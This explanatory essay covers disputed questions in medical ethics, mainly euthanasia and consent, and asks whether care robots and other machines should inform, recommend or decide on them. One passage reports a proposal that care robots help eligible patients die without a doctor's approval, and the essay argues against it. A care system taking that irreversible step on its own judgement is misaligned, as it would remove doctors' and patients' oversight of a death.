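# Disputed moral questions in medicine, such as euthanasia and consent, and whether machines should decide them

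## What makes a moral question contested, and what it would mean to automate it

Medical ethics is the study of how doctors, nurses and other health workers should treat patients. These professionals agree on most of their daily duties, such as telling the truth, keeping confidences, relieving pain and asking before operating. They still disagree on a few matters after decades of argument, the best known being whether a doctor may help a patient to die. Machine ethics is a younger field, between philosophy and computer science, that studies how machines should behave towards people. The two fields overlap wherever software or a robot looks after the sick.

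Such machines are already in people's homes. Nearly 1,000 people in Britain live with Genie, a robot that reminds them to take their medication and drink water, and alerts a care team if they stop responding, according to The Independent's *‘If it tells me to walk, I get my stick’*. O'Brien (2026), in *The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support*, described a wheeled robot in New Hampshire that prompts Brian Marquis, a 59-year-old with a brain injury and dementia, several times a day to eat, exercise and take his medicine. His wife can now leave him with it while she buys groceries.

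A hypothetical user of a system like these is 84, has advanced heart failure and lives alone. She has answered its morning reminder for a year. One day she replies that she has taken her tablets, that she is tired of taking them, and that she would like help to die. Her care plan covers tablets, meals, water and exercise, but the system must still do something next, even if it only sends the next scheduled reminder.

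### What she might be asking for

In euthanasia, a doctor ends a patient's life at the patient's request, usually by giving a drug. In physician-assisted suicide, the doctor supplies or prescribes the drug and the patient takes it. The *Declaration on Euthanasia and Physician-Assisted Suicide* (2019) from the World Medical Association (WMA), a federation of national doctors' bodies, defines both in much the same way, but adds that the patient must be capable of making the decision and must make the request voluntarily.

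Assisted dying is a useful umbrella term for euthanasia and assisted suicide because laws differ on which of the two they cover. Switzerland has tolerated assisted suicide for decades, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voluntary Euthanasia*, while Australian states allow euthanasia as well. In Queensland, 73 per cent of cases in 2024–25 were euthanasia and 27 per cent were assisted suicide, according to official figures in *An International Comparison of Assisted Dying Regimes*, a report by the think tank Cardus.

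The woman may mean neither, and may only want to stop taking tablets she is tired of. The WMA holds that a doctor who respects such a refusal does nothing unethical, even if the patient dies as a result.

The right to refuse comes with the requirement of informed consent, which is permission that a person gives voluntarily, with the capacity to decide, and after someone has explained what matters to the choice. *Decision making and consent*, guidance from the General Medical Council (GMC), requires UK doctors to have that consent, or some other valid authority, before they treat anyone. Capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at the time it must be made. Under section 3 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which covers England and Wales, people lack this ability if they cannot understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision by any means.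 Failing at one of the four is enough, though retaining the information only briefly does not by itself count as failing. Doctors must presume that an adult has capacity, and the GMC allows them to find it missing only for a specific decision at a specific time, so a patient who cannot weigh up a complex operation may still be able to decide whether to refuse a meal.

The machines in these homes work in a restricted domain, a limited field of work with a known range of tasks, roles and rules. Marquis's care protocol, posted on the apartment wall, has exercise instructions, meal and medicine reminders, an evening routine, and washing prompts that start only once he has gone into the bathroom. Within those limits, the robot is a modest example of an autonomous system, which is software or a robot that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. A restricted domain lets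 designers anticipate most of what will happen, but not everything, because the patient can still say anything.

### Missing facts, hard cases and contested questions

Many requests outside the protocol raise no moral puzzle, and many moral puzzles have answers that professionals would accept. For example, the researchers Susan and Michael Anderson programmed a small humanoid robot to remind patients to take their medicine. According to the trade publication McKnight's, the robot drops the matter if a patient refuses a painkiller that can safely wait, but it can report a refusal of essential insulin. The difference between the two cases is a fact about the drug. A system that has no record of which drug is in the cup, or of whether the patient swallowed the same tablet an hour ago, is missing facts, and the solution is to find them.

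Other cases are still difficult once the facts are known. The philosopher Tatjana Kochetkova, in the opening chapter of van Rysewyk and Pontier's *Machine Medical Ethics* (2015), starts with a hospital patient who is watching a favourite television programme and reacts angrily to a medicine reminder. A nurse has to balance the benefit of the tablet against the patient's freedom to be left in peace, and two nurses might well act differently. If they discussed the patient's chart, though, they would probably agree. If the illness is mild, another reminder may do more harm than good. If skipping the dose is serious, the nurse should remind the patient again and, if necessary, tell the doctor. Kochetkova reaches much the same answer for a robot. This is a hard case, meaning one on which experts disagree at first but agree after discussion. It then becomes a consensus case, in which nearly all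 the relevant professionals judge the same action to be right.

A moral question is contested when informed, competent professionals still disagree about it after sharing the facts and the arguments. Suppose a woman has been asking her doctors for a lethal drug for weeks, and they have established the relevant facts: she has months to live, her palliative care is good, she is not depressed, and she clearly has capacity. One doctor thinks that giving her the drug would be a last act of care. A colleague who has read the same file and respects her just as much thinks that a doctor must never do it. The American Medical Association recognises in a note to its *Opinion 5.7 Physician-Assisted Suicide* (2025) that supporters and opponents share the values of care, compassion, respect and dignity, but draw different conclusions from them "in equally good faith".

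Calling a question contested describes the state of opinion in a profession. The question may still have a right answer, and one of the two doctors may simply be mistaken. Professional opinion also changes. Doctors used to make decisions in what they judged to be the patient's best interests and then inform the patient. Kochetkova traces the shift towards shared decisions through the decades after the Second World War. Most doctors would now object to the older approach, which their predecessors considered ordinary good practice.

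Competent people give different answers to both hard cases and contested questions. One can tell the two apart by letting people discuss their answers and seeing what disagreement remains. For *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 49 papers on ethical machines, two philosophers and a computer scientist sorted the papers by the ethical theory behind each system. They compared answers, discussed the differences and sorted again over several rounds, until they disagreed on only four papers. The stakes are much lower in sorting papers than in ending lives, so the proportion is no guide to medicine. The procedure is still worth copying, because a count of first-round disagreements overstates how much is really in dispute.

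The woman's request involves all of these difficulties. Facts are missing about whether a different diuretic would ease her breathlessness. Judging whether low mood has impaired her capacity is often a hard case. If it has not, whether anyone should help her to die is contested. A designer who treated the whole request as contested might leave her without a change of diuretic that would have made her want to live.

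### Informing, recommending, and deciding

"Automating" an answer to her could mean several things. A machine informs when it gives a person facts or arguments and leaves the choice to them. It recommends when it presents one option as the better one. It decides and acts when it chooses an option and carries it out without a person's approval. The two doctors' disagreement is the same in each case, but its consequences differ.

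They are greatest where the machine decides. Ryan Tonkens proposes this in another chapter of van Rysewyk and Pontier's collection, arguing that care robots should help eligible patients to die at their sound request, partly because those patients would no longer depend on finding a willing doctor. The machine would then apply its designer's side of the dispute to every patient, with nobody at the bedside who might have hesitated, and a death cannot be reversed. Building the machine to do nothing does not avoid the problem, since a decision not to act also has a moral dimension, as Tolmeijer and colleagues point out.

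A recommendation leaves a doctor or patient free to disagree, so a wrong one should do less damage. How much less depends on who receives it. Tara, who has learning disabilities and very limited vision, uses a robot called Genie, and she told The Independent that when it prompts her, "I know I have to do it." When it tells her to go for a walk, she gets her stick. She is one user talking about walks and tablets, and her account doesn't show that she would defer in the same way about her own death. Still, a person who has spent a year doing what a device suggests may treat its advice as an instruction. A manufacturer's setting also reaches every home with the device in it, while a doctor with a firm view on euthanasia advises only one list of patients.

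Most information a machine could give patients is harmless, but some of it is morally contested. The AMA's definition of physician-assisted suicide includes a doctor who provides the "means and/or information" for the act, and its example includes telling the patient the lethal dose. The WMA holds that no doctor should have to make a referral for assisted dying. A machine that gives a patient a willing doctor's telephone number is therefore doing something that some doctors would in good conscience refuse to do, though others would think it failed the patient if it withheld the number. Even at this level the designer has to choose what to include, but the patient keeps far more control over what follows.

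The usual terms for how a machine arrives at its output come from the philosopher James Moor. In his *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, an implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations, typically about safety, built into its design, like a cash machine that limits withdrawals. An explicit ethical agent can process ethical information about varied situations and work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Moor (2007) allowed in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* that the difference may sometimes be only one of degree.

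The robot in the Marquis home, which follows a protocol, is close to the implicit end, while a robot that weighs a patient's autonomy against the benefit of a dose is partway to the explicit end. Moor thought explicit agents were still futuristic when he drew the distinction, but a present-day language model can set out the competing considerations in the case of the refused tablet and defend a conclusion.

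A machine that can reason about a decision is not necessarily the right one to make it. Moor gives the example of a robot that is competent to choose a woman's next meal, when she would justifiably prefer to choose for herself. He also thought competence would be difficult to measure. One could compare a robot's decisions with people's, but people often disagree about ethics, so he preferred to ask the robot for its justifications and judge those. On a contested question, the comparison can't measure competence, because either answer matches that of some competent doctor. Justifications are more useful, because a good one is evidence that the machine can handle the arguments. But they don't settle the question, since the two doctors at the bedside can both give good justifications and still disagree.

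### What codes and laws settle

A designer might hope to avoid the philosophical questions by programming a machine with medicine's many rules. Professional codes set duties of different strengths. In the AMA's *Preface & Preamble*, "must" means a doctor has no discretion, "should" marks what the profession expects in most instances, and "may" marks what is permissible under stated conditions. The AMA's ethical opinions are guidance, not law, but medical societies can discipline members who violate them. Lawmakers also impose duties, such as getting consent, and they forbid some acts and permit others, with rules that courts can enforce. The law may let individual doctors decide whether to take part in acts it permits.

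People often confuse legal permission with moral approval. A legislature that permits euthanasia has decided that the state will not punish a doctor who follows the procedure, without deciding that the doctor ought to perform it or that those who object are wrong. Some members may have voted for the bill because they thought euthanasia right, and others because they preferred regulation to a hidden practice, even though they thought euthanasia wrong. Across a border, the same injection may be a crime, although the patient, the drug and the reasons are unchanged. A ban also leaves the moral question open. The AMA states, "Conduct that is legally permissible may be ethically unacceptable." It adds that the law sometimes mandates unethical conduct, and that in exceptional circumstances a doctor's ethical responsibilities should override an unjust law.

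Law, professional ethics and individual conscience can conflict over assisted suicide. The AMA opposes the practice as fundamentally incompatible with the doctor's role as healer. Yet doctors who take part where it is legal, after due moral consideration and in accordance with conscience, do not violate the AMA's Code. A programmer would have to encode both the objection and the assurance that doctors may take part anyway. Human doctors can work under such a rule because each can rely on their own conscience, but the rule does not specify what a machine should use instead.

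A machine could handle moral disagreement in at least four ways. It could decide only where professionals agree and leave everything else to people, as Kochetkova recommends. It could apply settled law, so that a patient who meets the legal conditions gets what the law allows. It could follow the patient's own values, as far as anyone can establish them, whatever her doctors believe. Or it could present the best case for each side and leave the decision to the person who has to make it.

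## Why doctors still disagree about euthanasia

All four approaches assume that the disagreement among doctors is real and will last. If it came only from missing facts or unclear terms, a designer could wait for better evidence or definitions. Those problems explain some of the disagreement about euthanasia, but much of it has other causes.

### Where doctors stand

In February 2020 the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' trade union and professional body, invited about 150,000 members to take a survey on assisted dying, and 28,986 replied. The BMA (2020) asked whether they supported or opposed, in principle, changing the law so that doctors could prescribe lethal drugs for eligible patients to take themselves, and then asked the same about doctors administering the drugs. Eligible patients were adults with capacity who had made a voluntary request and had a terminal illness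 or a serious physical illness that caused intolerable suffering nobody could relieve.

| | Doctor prescribes, patient takes the drug | Doctor administers the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Support a change in the law | 50% | 37% |
| Oppose it | 39% | 46% |
| Undecided | 11% | 17% |
| Would take part if it were legal | 36% | 26% |
| Would not take part | 45% | 54% |

Only 19 per cent of members replied, and the pollsters did not weight the results, so the percentages may be some way off for the profession as a whole. The BMA had long refused to poll its members on the subject. *Assisted dying*, a defence of that policy in the BMJ, gave as one reason that people at either end of the debate could organise to swing the vote. But the replies alone show that doctors are divided, with more than 14,000 members in favour of letting doctors prescribe and more than 11,000 against, whatever the other 120,000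 think.

The doctors who spend most time with dying patients are the most opposed. In palliative medicine, 76 per cent were against a law on prescribing, compared with 52 per cent in geriatric medicine and 50 per cent in clinical oncology. Among anaesthetists and emergency doctors, 62 per cent were in favour, the same share as among medical students. A single survey can't show whether the students' support means that the profession is changing or whether students change their minds once they have patients.

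The BMA had opposed assisted dying since the 1950s, except for a brief spell of neutrality in 2005–06. *BMA adopts neutral position on physician-assisted dying* (Chisholm, 2021) reports that the BMA's representative body voted to become neutral again in September 2021, after a debate that drew on the survey.

Doctors also disagree in places where euthanasia is already legal. Belgium allows it for psychiatric illness. *Belgian psychiatrists’ attitudes towards, and readiness to engage in, euthanasia assessment procedures* reports that most of the Dutch-speaking psychiatrists surveyed wanted this to continue, but almost one in three opposed it, and only a minority would take an active part. It contrasts this majority with surveys in Canada and Switzerland, where psychiatrists tended to oppose allowing it.

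Professional bodies have taken different positions. The WMA and the AMA are both firmly opposed. The AMA's *Physician-Assisted Suicide* opinion objects on the basis of the doctor's role as healer, and also predicts that the practice would do more harm than good and might be impossible to control. When the AMA's ethics council recommended leaving the code unchanged in 2019, delegates adopted its report by 360 votes to 190, according to Psychiatric News. The 190 delegates who voted against it did not necessarily support assisted suicide, since the report also defended the right of individual doctors to take part.

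The Royal College of Psychiatrists takes no side on the principle of assisted dying, but it has objected to particular bills. After the November 2024 vote in Parliament, RCPsych (2024) said its surveys had found similar numbers of psychiatrists for and against, and the college was still neutral in September 2026 (RCPsych, 2026). RCPsych (2025) said the college could not support the bill for England and Wales as it stood, and wanted it to rule out eligibility based on the physical effects of a mental disorder such as anorexia. In March 2026 the college's Scottish branch opposed Scotland's bill after members of the Scottish Parliament removed a section that the branch thought protected psychiatrists and other health workers, according to RCPsych's *Assisted dying/assisted suicide*.

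MPs have been about as divided as the doctors. In November 2024 they backed the Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill for England and Wales by 330 votes to 275. They backed it again in 2025, by a majority of 23, but members of the House of Lords effectively filibustered it. According to *Assisted dying bill defeated in House of Commons* (Bone, 2026), Lauren Edwards, a Labour MP, introduced a nearly identical bill on 17 June 2026. It would have allowed adults with less than six months to live to apply for an assisted death, which two doctors and an expert panel would have had to approve. MPs rejected it on 11 September 2026 by 286 votes to 270.

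That was a free vote, with the government neutral. The Associated Press' *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying* (2026) describes one MP, Janet Daby, who had backed the earlier bill but switched sides after nightmares about death, because she had never been entirely comfortable with her vote. In about fifteen months, a majority of 23 in favour became a majority of 16 against, with hardly any change to the text.

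### Killing and letting die

The WMA opposes euthanasia but does not oppose respecting a patient's refusal of treatment. Under this position, a doctor may switch off a paralysed woman's ventilator if she asks. If another woman has the same illness and the same wish to die but can breathe unaided, the doctor may not give her a lethal injection. Anyone who defends treating the two women differently has to explain why killing is worse than letting die, or find some other difference between the cases.

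The philosopher James Rachels argued in *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (1975) that killing is not in itself worse than letting someone die. He imagined a man called Smith who drowns his six-year-old cousin in the bath to inherit money. Jones has the same motive and plan, but as he walks in, his cousin slips, hits his head and goes under. Jones watches him drown, ready to push him back down if he surfaces. Jones seems no better than Smith, although he only lets the boy die. Rachels added that once a doctor and patient have decided that death is preferable, stopping treatment can be crueller than killing the patient, because death may then take days.

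Winston Nesbitt replied in *Is Killing No Worse Than Letting Die?* (1995) that Rachels's example is skewed because Jones is also prepared to kill, which may be why he seems as bad as Smith. A man who would let a stranger die for money but would never kill for it is still bad, but less dangerous than Smith. Shelly Kagan argued more generally in *The Additive Fallacy* (1988) that a factor may make no difference in one pair of cases but still make a difference in others. So the bath example shows at most that killing is not always worse than letting die.

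In a 1977 reply to Rachels, Thomas Sullivan argued that Rachels had attacked the wrong distinction. Traditional medical ethics, he said, forbids doctors to aim at a patient's death, whether by act or omission. A doctor who stops a burdensome treatment normally aims to remove the burden and only foresees the death. This distinction works well in many cases, but it is harder to apply to the woman on the ventilator if she says plainly that she wants it off so that she will die. Most doctors would still switch it off, because she has a right to refuse it.

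Philippa Foot's *Euthanasia* (1977) explains the right to refuse treatment as part of a right to be left alone. Killing people normally violates this right, while letting them die is at worst a failure to help. Keeping a ventilator running against a woman's will interferes with her, so the doctor should stop. But people can waive a right to be left alone, and Foot accepted that killing someone who sincerely asks for it need not violate their rights. This means that one of the best reasons for thinking killing is worse than letting die is weakest in voluntary euthanasia, the case doctors are arguing about. Opponents need a further reason, such as that nobody can waive the right to life, or that a doctor must never aim at a death, whoever asks for it. Many opponents do hold one of these views, and they aren't confused in doing so.

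Doctors on both sides can know exactly what the drug does and still disagree, so more facts would not help. Clearer definitions help a little, because a doctor who calls switching off a ventilator "killing" and a colleague who calls it "letting die" may agree on everything except the word. A narrower law, limited to drugs that patients take themselves, helps more. Of the BMA members who supported prescribing, 70 per cent also supported administering, 10 per cent opposed it and the rest were undecided. Such a law would therefore gain support from some doctors who object to giving the injection. But it would exclude patients who can't take the drug unaided, and unfairness to those patients was the most common reason members gave for letting doctors administer it.

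### Whose interests should count for more

The patient's right to choose was the reason BMA members gave most often (28 per cent) when they explained their views on prescribing in their own words. The argument is strong, because a competent adult who is dying knows better than anyone what her last weeks are worth to her. Doctors already let her refuse life-saving treatment, even if they think her reasons foolish, so it is hard for them to say that her judgement isn't good enough for this decision. And if they turn her down to protect other patients who might be pressured, she suffers for those patients' sake.

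The usual objection to legal euthanasia is that relatives will push some patients to ask for it, which safeguards might prevent, at least in principle. David Velleman's *Against the Right to Die* (1992) raises a harder objection, that the option itself can harm people who never wanted it. A man who has no legal way to die doesn't have to justify staying alive. Once he can legally choose to die, his family may wonder why he hasn't, and he may feel that he has to justify what his care costs them. He might then choose death rationally, without being coerced, and still be worse off for having had the choice. A panel that interviewed him would miss this harm, because it would find a competent adult with a settled wish to die.

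Supporters can answer that some patients already live with such a choice. People on dialysis may stop whenever they like, and hardly anyone proposes taking that right away to spare them from having to justify continuing treatment. This answer seems right, but it doesn't show how many more people would feel that pressure if every terminally ill adult had the option of euthanasia.

Some of the disagreement is open to evidence. Wilson Jones (2026), drawing on three decades as a psychiatrist, including years in a hospice, wrote in *“Assisted dying” and the psychiatric reality of death* that hopelessness and the sense of being a burden can change dramatically while the physical illness stays the same. She cited estimates that between 25 and 77 per cent of terminally ill patients have major depression, a range so wide that it mostly shows how uncertain the figure is. In *Assisted dying Bill risks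 preventable deaths of people with treatable mental illness* (2025), RCPsych warned MPs that terminal illness is itself a risk factor for suicide, and that a treatable mental illness may be the cause of a wish to die. Depression doesn't always remove capacity, though, and it is also uncertain how reliably doctors can judge capacity.

Evidence from places with assisted dying is more reassuring. Margaret Battin and colleagues (2007) looked at who had used it in Oregon and the Netherlands. They found no heightened risk for the elderly, women, the poor or people with physical disabilities, among other groups, and a higher rate only among people with AIDS. This counts against the fear that legal assisted dying mainly takes the lives of the disadvantaged. It is much weaker evidence about family pressure, which rich patients can also face. Statistics would not record subtle pressure, such as a daughter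 sighing whenever the care home's bill arrives.

Better evidence would change some minds. Zubir Ahmed, a surgeon and MP, told the Commons that when he has to say whether someone has six months to live, he is wrong as often as he is right. A reliable test of life expectancy would resolve that concern. Among the BMA members who commented, 14 per cent wanted the focus to be on better palliative care, and RCP and RCPsych (2025), the colleges of physicians and psychiatrists, asked MPs to consider unequal access to services when judging the bill. Good hospice care for everyone would remove that objection and might prevent some requests to die.

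Suppose everyone agreed that a law would spare 1,000 people a year a bad death, but would end five lives because of pressure that nobody noticed. Some would still call it a good law, and others would call it intolerable. If safeguards cut the five to two, only a few people would change their minds. Restricting the law to patients with only weeks left would reduce the amount of life lost to each mistake, but it would also turn away people with years of suffering ahead. The remaining disagreement is about how to weigh two kinds of harm to different people, and no study can settle that.

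### What a doctor is for

BMA members' most common objection was that prescribing lethal drugs goes against the role of a doctor. Leon Kass, a doctor and philosopher, defended that view in *Neither for Love nor Money* (1989). Patients let doctors drug them unconscious and cut them open. Kass argued that they can safely trust doctors with that much power only if killing is completely forbidden. If killing becomes a treatment, a patient has to rely on each doctor's opinion that she is not yet a candidate for it.

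Supporters think this gives too little weight to suffering. Doctors often can't cure someone with days to live, and their job is then to make those days bearable. The AMA itself calls the relief of suffering a central goal of medicine and tells doctors not to abandon patients they can't cure. Supporters think a doctor who has tried everything else and then refuses a patient's request to die is abandoning that patient.

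Kass's point about trust is partly empirical. *Do Doctors Differentiate Between Suicide and Physician-Assisted Death?* reports that a 2016 Dutch evaluation found that 88 per cent of the public supported the euthanasia law. That suggests legal euthanasia has not made the Dutch afraid of their doctors, although people can support the law and still be wary of their own doctor when they are ill. Studies that asked frail patients directly would be better evidence. If they found no loss of trust anywhere, Kass's argument would be much weaker, but the finding would not sway a doctor who thinks that killing is not part of medicine.

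*Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), by the philosopher W. B. Gallie, describes concepts that stand for a valued achievement with several parts, which people rank differently while all claiming to follow the same original example. Gallie's examples included art and democracy. The medical ideas of a "healer" and a "good doctor" also fit the description fairly well. Both sides of the euthanasia debate claim the tradition of Hippocrates, but one gives priority to protecting life and the other to relieving suffering. A dictionary definition won't settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about which aim should come first.

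There is decent evidence that doctors' disagreement about euthanasia is not mainly about words. The British Medical Association knew that each side distrusts the other's vocabulary, so it described the acts in plain terms and avoided loaded labels as far as it could. Members who had read exactly what the doctor would do still disagreed.

Taking euthanasia out of ordinary medicine would do more to meet this objection about the doctor's role than a new definition could. Among the members who commented on taking part, 10 per cent said that they would support a patient through the process but would leave the act itself to specialists or a separate agency. A special service, or in theory a machine, would let other doctors keep the role they believe in. But it would meet only that objection. People who think that killing is wrong, or that the law endangers vulnerable people, would have no reason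 to object less if someone outside the profession did it.

### Legalisation moves the argument to eligibility

A country that allows assisted dying has to decide who may have it. The Dutch have argued about this the longest. Their Supreme Court ruled in 1994 that eligibility depends on how unbearable the suffering is, whatever its cause, so psychiatric patients can qualify. Under the 2002 law, a doctor must be satisfied that the request is voluntary and well considered and that the suffering is unbearable, with no prospect of improvement. Doctor and patient must also agree that there is no reasonable alternative, and an independent doctor must see the patient. Regional committees review each case after the death.

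*Euthanasia and Assisted Suicide of Patients With Psychiatric Disorders in the Netherlands* (Kim, De Vries and Peteet, 2016) examined how doctors applied those rules in 66 psychiatric cases from 2011 to 2014 that the committees had published online. Two psychiatrists coded the patients' histories, the doctors' opinions and the committees' findings from the reports. Most of the patients had been ill for more than ten years, and just over half had attempted suicide.

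In 16 of the 66 cases, or 24 per cent, the doctors involved disagreed. Eight of those disagreements were at least partly about whether the patient was competent to make the request, and 13 were about whether the condition was beyond treatment. Only one was about whether the suffering was unbearable. In most of the 16 cases, the doctor went ahead with the disagreement unresolved. In eight cases, a consulting psychiatrist thought the patient did not meet the legal criteria, while a primary care consultant thought she did. The committees discussed the disagreement in their assessments of only two of the 16 cases. They faulted one of the 110 psychiatric cases reported in those years.

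The 24 per cent is a rough figure. Every patient in the study died by euthanasia or assisted suicide, so it leaves out requests that failed because a doctor objected. Doctors had earlier refused 21 of the 66 patients. In three of these cases the doctor later changed their mind, and the other 18 patients found a new doctor, usually through a mobile service called the End-of-Life Clinic. But the committees chose which cases to publish, and Kim and colleagues acknowledged that the unpublished ones may have been less controversial. On balance, the figure probably understates how often Dutch doctors disagreed about psychiatric requests.

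Better evidence could have settled some of these disputes, such as those about what a drug trial would have achieved. Others also depend on values. More than half of the patients had refused at least one treatment. Whether an illness is "untreatable" when the patient refuses a treatment that might work depends on how much one thinks a suffering person should have to try. One woman in her seventies had no health problems. She and her husband had decided years earlier that they would not live without each other, and a year after his death she called her life a "living hell". A consultant reported that she ate and slept well and did not feel depressed. It is hard to think of a test that could settle whether grief like hers is a reason for euthanasia.

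Psychiatric cases rose from only a few a year until 2010 to 115 in 2021, according to *Physician Assisted Death for Psychiatric Suffering*. In *Psychiatric Euthanasia in the Netherlands* (Psychiatric Times, 2026), three psychiatrists who oppose the trend report 219 cases in 2024, with cases among people under 30 rising from 5 in 2020 to 30 in 2024. They also claim that patients shop around for permissive doctors.

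Some of their numbers are doubtful. They put the cases in 2011 at 2, where Kim and colleagues counted 13, which makes the rise look steeper. They also estimate that 7,300 young people applied in 2024, assuming that about 3 per cent of young applicants receive euthanasia. They seem to have divided the number of deaths at all ages by 3 per cent. Dividing only the 30 deaths of people under 30 gives about 1,000 applicants. The rise is still real and large, but most psychiatrists have not embraced the practice. As requests grew, Dutch psychiatrists became more reluctant to consider them, according to *Considerations by Dutch Psychiatrists Regarding Euthanasia and Physician-Assisted Suicide in Psychiatry* (2019).

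Dementia has caused a similar dispute. Dutch law allows a doctor to act on a written request that a patient made before losing capacity. But according to *Opinions about euthanasia and advanced dementia*, the Royal Dutch Medical Association advised in 2010 and 2012 that doctors must still be able to communicate directly with the patient. Dutch doctors are stricter about these cases than patients and the public. *Euthanasia for people with psychiatric disorders or dementia in Belgium* reports that the physicians who reported the cases expected death in the foreseeable future for only 27 per cent of the patients with dementia and 8 per cent of those with a mood disorder.

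Opponents fear a slippery slope, and 12 per cent of the BMA members who commented on prescribing raised that worry or a similar one. The record is mixed. Oregon has kept its six-month limit since its law took effect in 1997. In 2021, five years after legalising the practice, Canada dropped its requirement that death be reasonably foreseeable. The Dutch did not change their law, which was open to psychiatric patients from the start, but the number of patients who asked and the number of doctors who agreed did change. A review on the law site Jotwell cites the study by Kim and colleagues as evidence that American states were right to require a terminal illness, since that leaves less room for misuse.

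A strict limit reduces disagreement of this kind because doctors have less to judge. But the limit is hard to defend on the grounds that usually persuade people to legalise assisted dying. If the law is meant to let people escape unbearable suffering, thirty years of untreatable depression seems as good a case as six months of cancer. Many supporters accept this and want wider laws, while opponents accept it and conclude that a country should not legalise at all. A legislature can keep a strict limit, as Oregon's has, but some patients who narrowly fail to qualify will suffer more than some who do.

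### Why the two sides don't converge

John Rawls thought that we should expect this sort of disagreement among reasonable people, even when they are honest, intelligent and careful in their reasoning. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he called its causes the burdens of judgment. Evidence can be conflicting and hard to assess. People who agree on what matters may weigh it differently, and concepts such as "unbearable" are vague in borderline cases. People also judge evidence and values in the light of their whole life experience, which differs from person to person. Rawls did not conclude from this that there is no right answer.

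Doctors in different specialties seem to disagree about euthanasia partly because they have had different experiences with dying patients. A palliative doctor may have seen many patients ask to die and then stop asking once their pain was treated. An emergency doctor sees patients when their care has failed. Each has learned something true about dying. Talking about their cases might bring their views closer, but it would not give either doctor the other's years of experience.

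Bias may also help explain why the disagreement persists. Palliative doctors have built careers on the belief that good care makes euthanasia unnecessary, and people who already believed this may have been more likely to choose the field. Religion plays some part as well. Of the members who commented on prescribing, 9 per cent gave personal ethical or religious beliefs as a reason for opposing it. Supporters have biases too. A healthy doctor who imagines being old and dependent may overestimate how bad it is for people living that way, and a doctor who has watched one terrible death may generalise from it.

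Doctors have been wrong for long periods. In 1961, Donald Oken found that 90 per cent of the doctors he surveyed preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. When Dennis Novack and colleagues repeated the survey in 1979, 97 per cent preferred to tell them. Few doctors today would call the older view a reasonable alternative. The burdens of judgment don't rule out that one side of the euthanasia debate will look just as mistaken in fifty years.

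Researchers could at least partly test the accusation of bias. If religion explained most of the opposition in palliative medicine, non-religious palliative doctors should hold much the same views as non-religious anaesthetists. If clinical experience explained it, junior doctors should become more opposed during their palliative training. Results like these would give some reason to trust one group's judgement more than another's. Without them, a designer who dismisses one side as biased is probably relying on a prior opinion about euthanasia.

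## Why agreement on consent breaks down in particular cases

Almost all doctors agree that they shouldn't operate on competent adults without asking them, which makes consent look like an easier subject than euthanasia. Disagreement starts when somebody has to decide whether a particular patient's yes or no counts.

In Re T (1992), the English Court of Appeal had to decide whether a patient's refusal of a blood transfusion was valid. The patient, a 20-year-old woman who was 34 weeks pregnant, was in hospital after a car accident. She was not a Jehovah's Witness, but her mother was, and after the two had spent time alone together she told staff that she did not want a transfusion. When she became critically ill, her father and boyfriend asked the courts to let doctors give her blood. The judges accepted that competent adults may refuse life-saving treatment, but allowed this transfusion because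 they thought that her mother's influence had undermined the refusal, and that she had not understood what refusing might mean.

### A judgement inside each condition

Consent and refusal must both be voluntary, but no patient decides free of all influence, and a mother may properly argue or even plead with her daughter. A doctor has to judge when persuasion becomes pressure the patient cannot resist, and that depends partly on how much say a family ought to have. If a woman refuses blood mainly because accepting it would devastate her mother, doctors may disagree about whether she gave in out of fear or chose to put her family first.

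The patient must also have enough information. English judges used to let the profession decide how much was enough, so a doctor had said enough if a responsible body of doctors would have said no more. The UK Supreme Court abandoned that test in 2015 in the case of Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes. Her obstetrician had not mentioned a 9 to 10 per cent risk that the baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. She thought most women told of the risk would ask for a caesarean, which she did not consider in their interests. The baby did get stuck, and has severe disabilities. UK doctors must now disclose any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would think significant, or that the doctor should realise this particular patient would think significant.

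Under the new test, a doctor still has to decide what a reasonable person cares about. *Reliability of clinical judgment for evaluation of informed consent* (Di Fazio, Morena and colleagues, 2024) reports that Italian law entitles patients to comprehensive information about their diagnosis, prognosis, alternatives and the consequences of refusing. But no conversation can cover everything, and a doctor who lists forty rare side effects may leave a frightened patient understanding less than before.

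The third condition, capacity, causes the most trouble. According to Di Fazio and colleagues, clinicians usually assess four abilities: understanding the relevant information, appreciating what it means for one's own situation, reasoning with it and expressing a choice. These are close to the abilities in the Mental Capacity Act.

Assessing these abilities takes judgement as well as measurement. Understanding comes in degrees, so somebody has to decide how much is enough. *Decision-Making Capacity to Refuse Treatment at the End of Life* criticises a standard under which a seriously ill old woman, Mrs P., would have needed to know what a "Quinton catheter" was. Appreciation is even harder to assess. A patient with anorexia may know that starvation can kill her and say that she would rather die than gain weight. Doctors have no scan or blood test to determine whether the illness has produced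 that preference. If it has, she may be unable to appreciate what is at stake, but if the preference is really her own, she was able to make the choice, terrible as it is.

Assessors can also mistake unusual priorities for bad reasoning. In a 2026 English High Court case, a man was suing a hospital trust over alleged breaches of confidence, and the trust's expert thought he lacked the capacity to conduct his claim. 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Report* (2026) quotes the judge's reasons for disagreeing. The expert could not explain how the man failed to weigh information without relying on her own view of how wisely he weighed it, and she admitted to an instinct "to protect people from themselves". The judge held that giving things different weight from other people did not in itself mean that he lacked capacity. The case concerned litigation, but a doctor could easily make the same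 mistake about a patient who refuses surgery.

Some critics think the four abilities take too little account of emotions and values, a complaint that Hermann, Trachsel and colleagues reviewed in *Emotion and Value in the Evaluation of Medical Decision-Making Capacity* (2016). According to Howe, some psychiatrists want a patient's choice to fit what she has valued in the past, and others want it to have a reasonable basis that other people can appreciate. These requirements would detect some patients whose depression or mania has changed what they want but not their ability to reason. They would also count against anyone who has had a change of heart, and the second would come close to requiring that the doctor approve of the decision.

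### Whether a riskier choice takes more capacity

A man with early dementia has pneumonia. He knows he is ill and that the antibiotics are meant to help, but he loses track when a doctor asks him to compare having them with not having them. If he agrees to the antibiotics, the doctor will treat him and nobody will ask about his capacity, but if he refuses, he will probably die, and the doctor will want to know how well he has understood.

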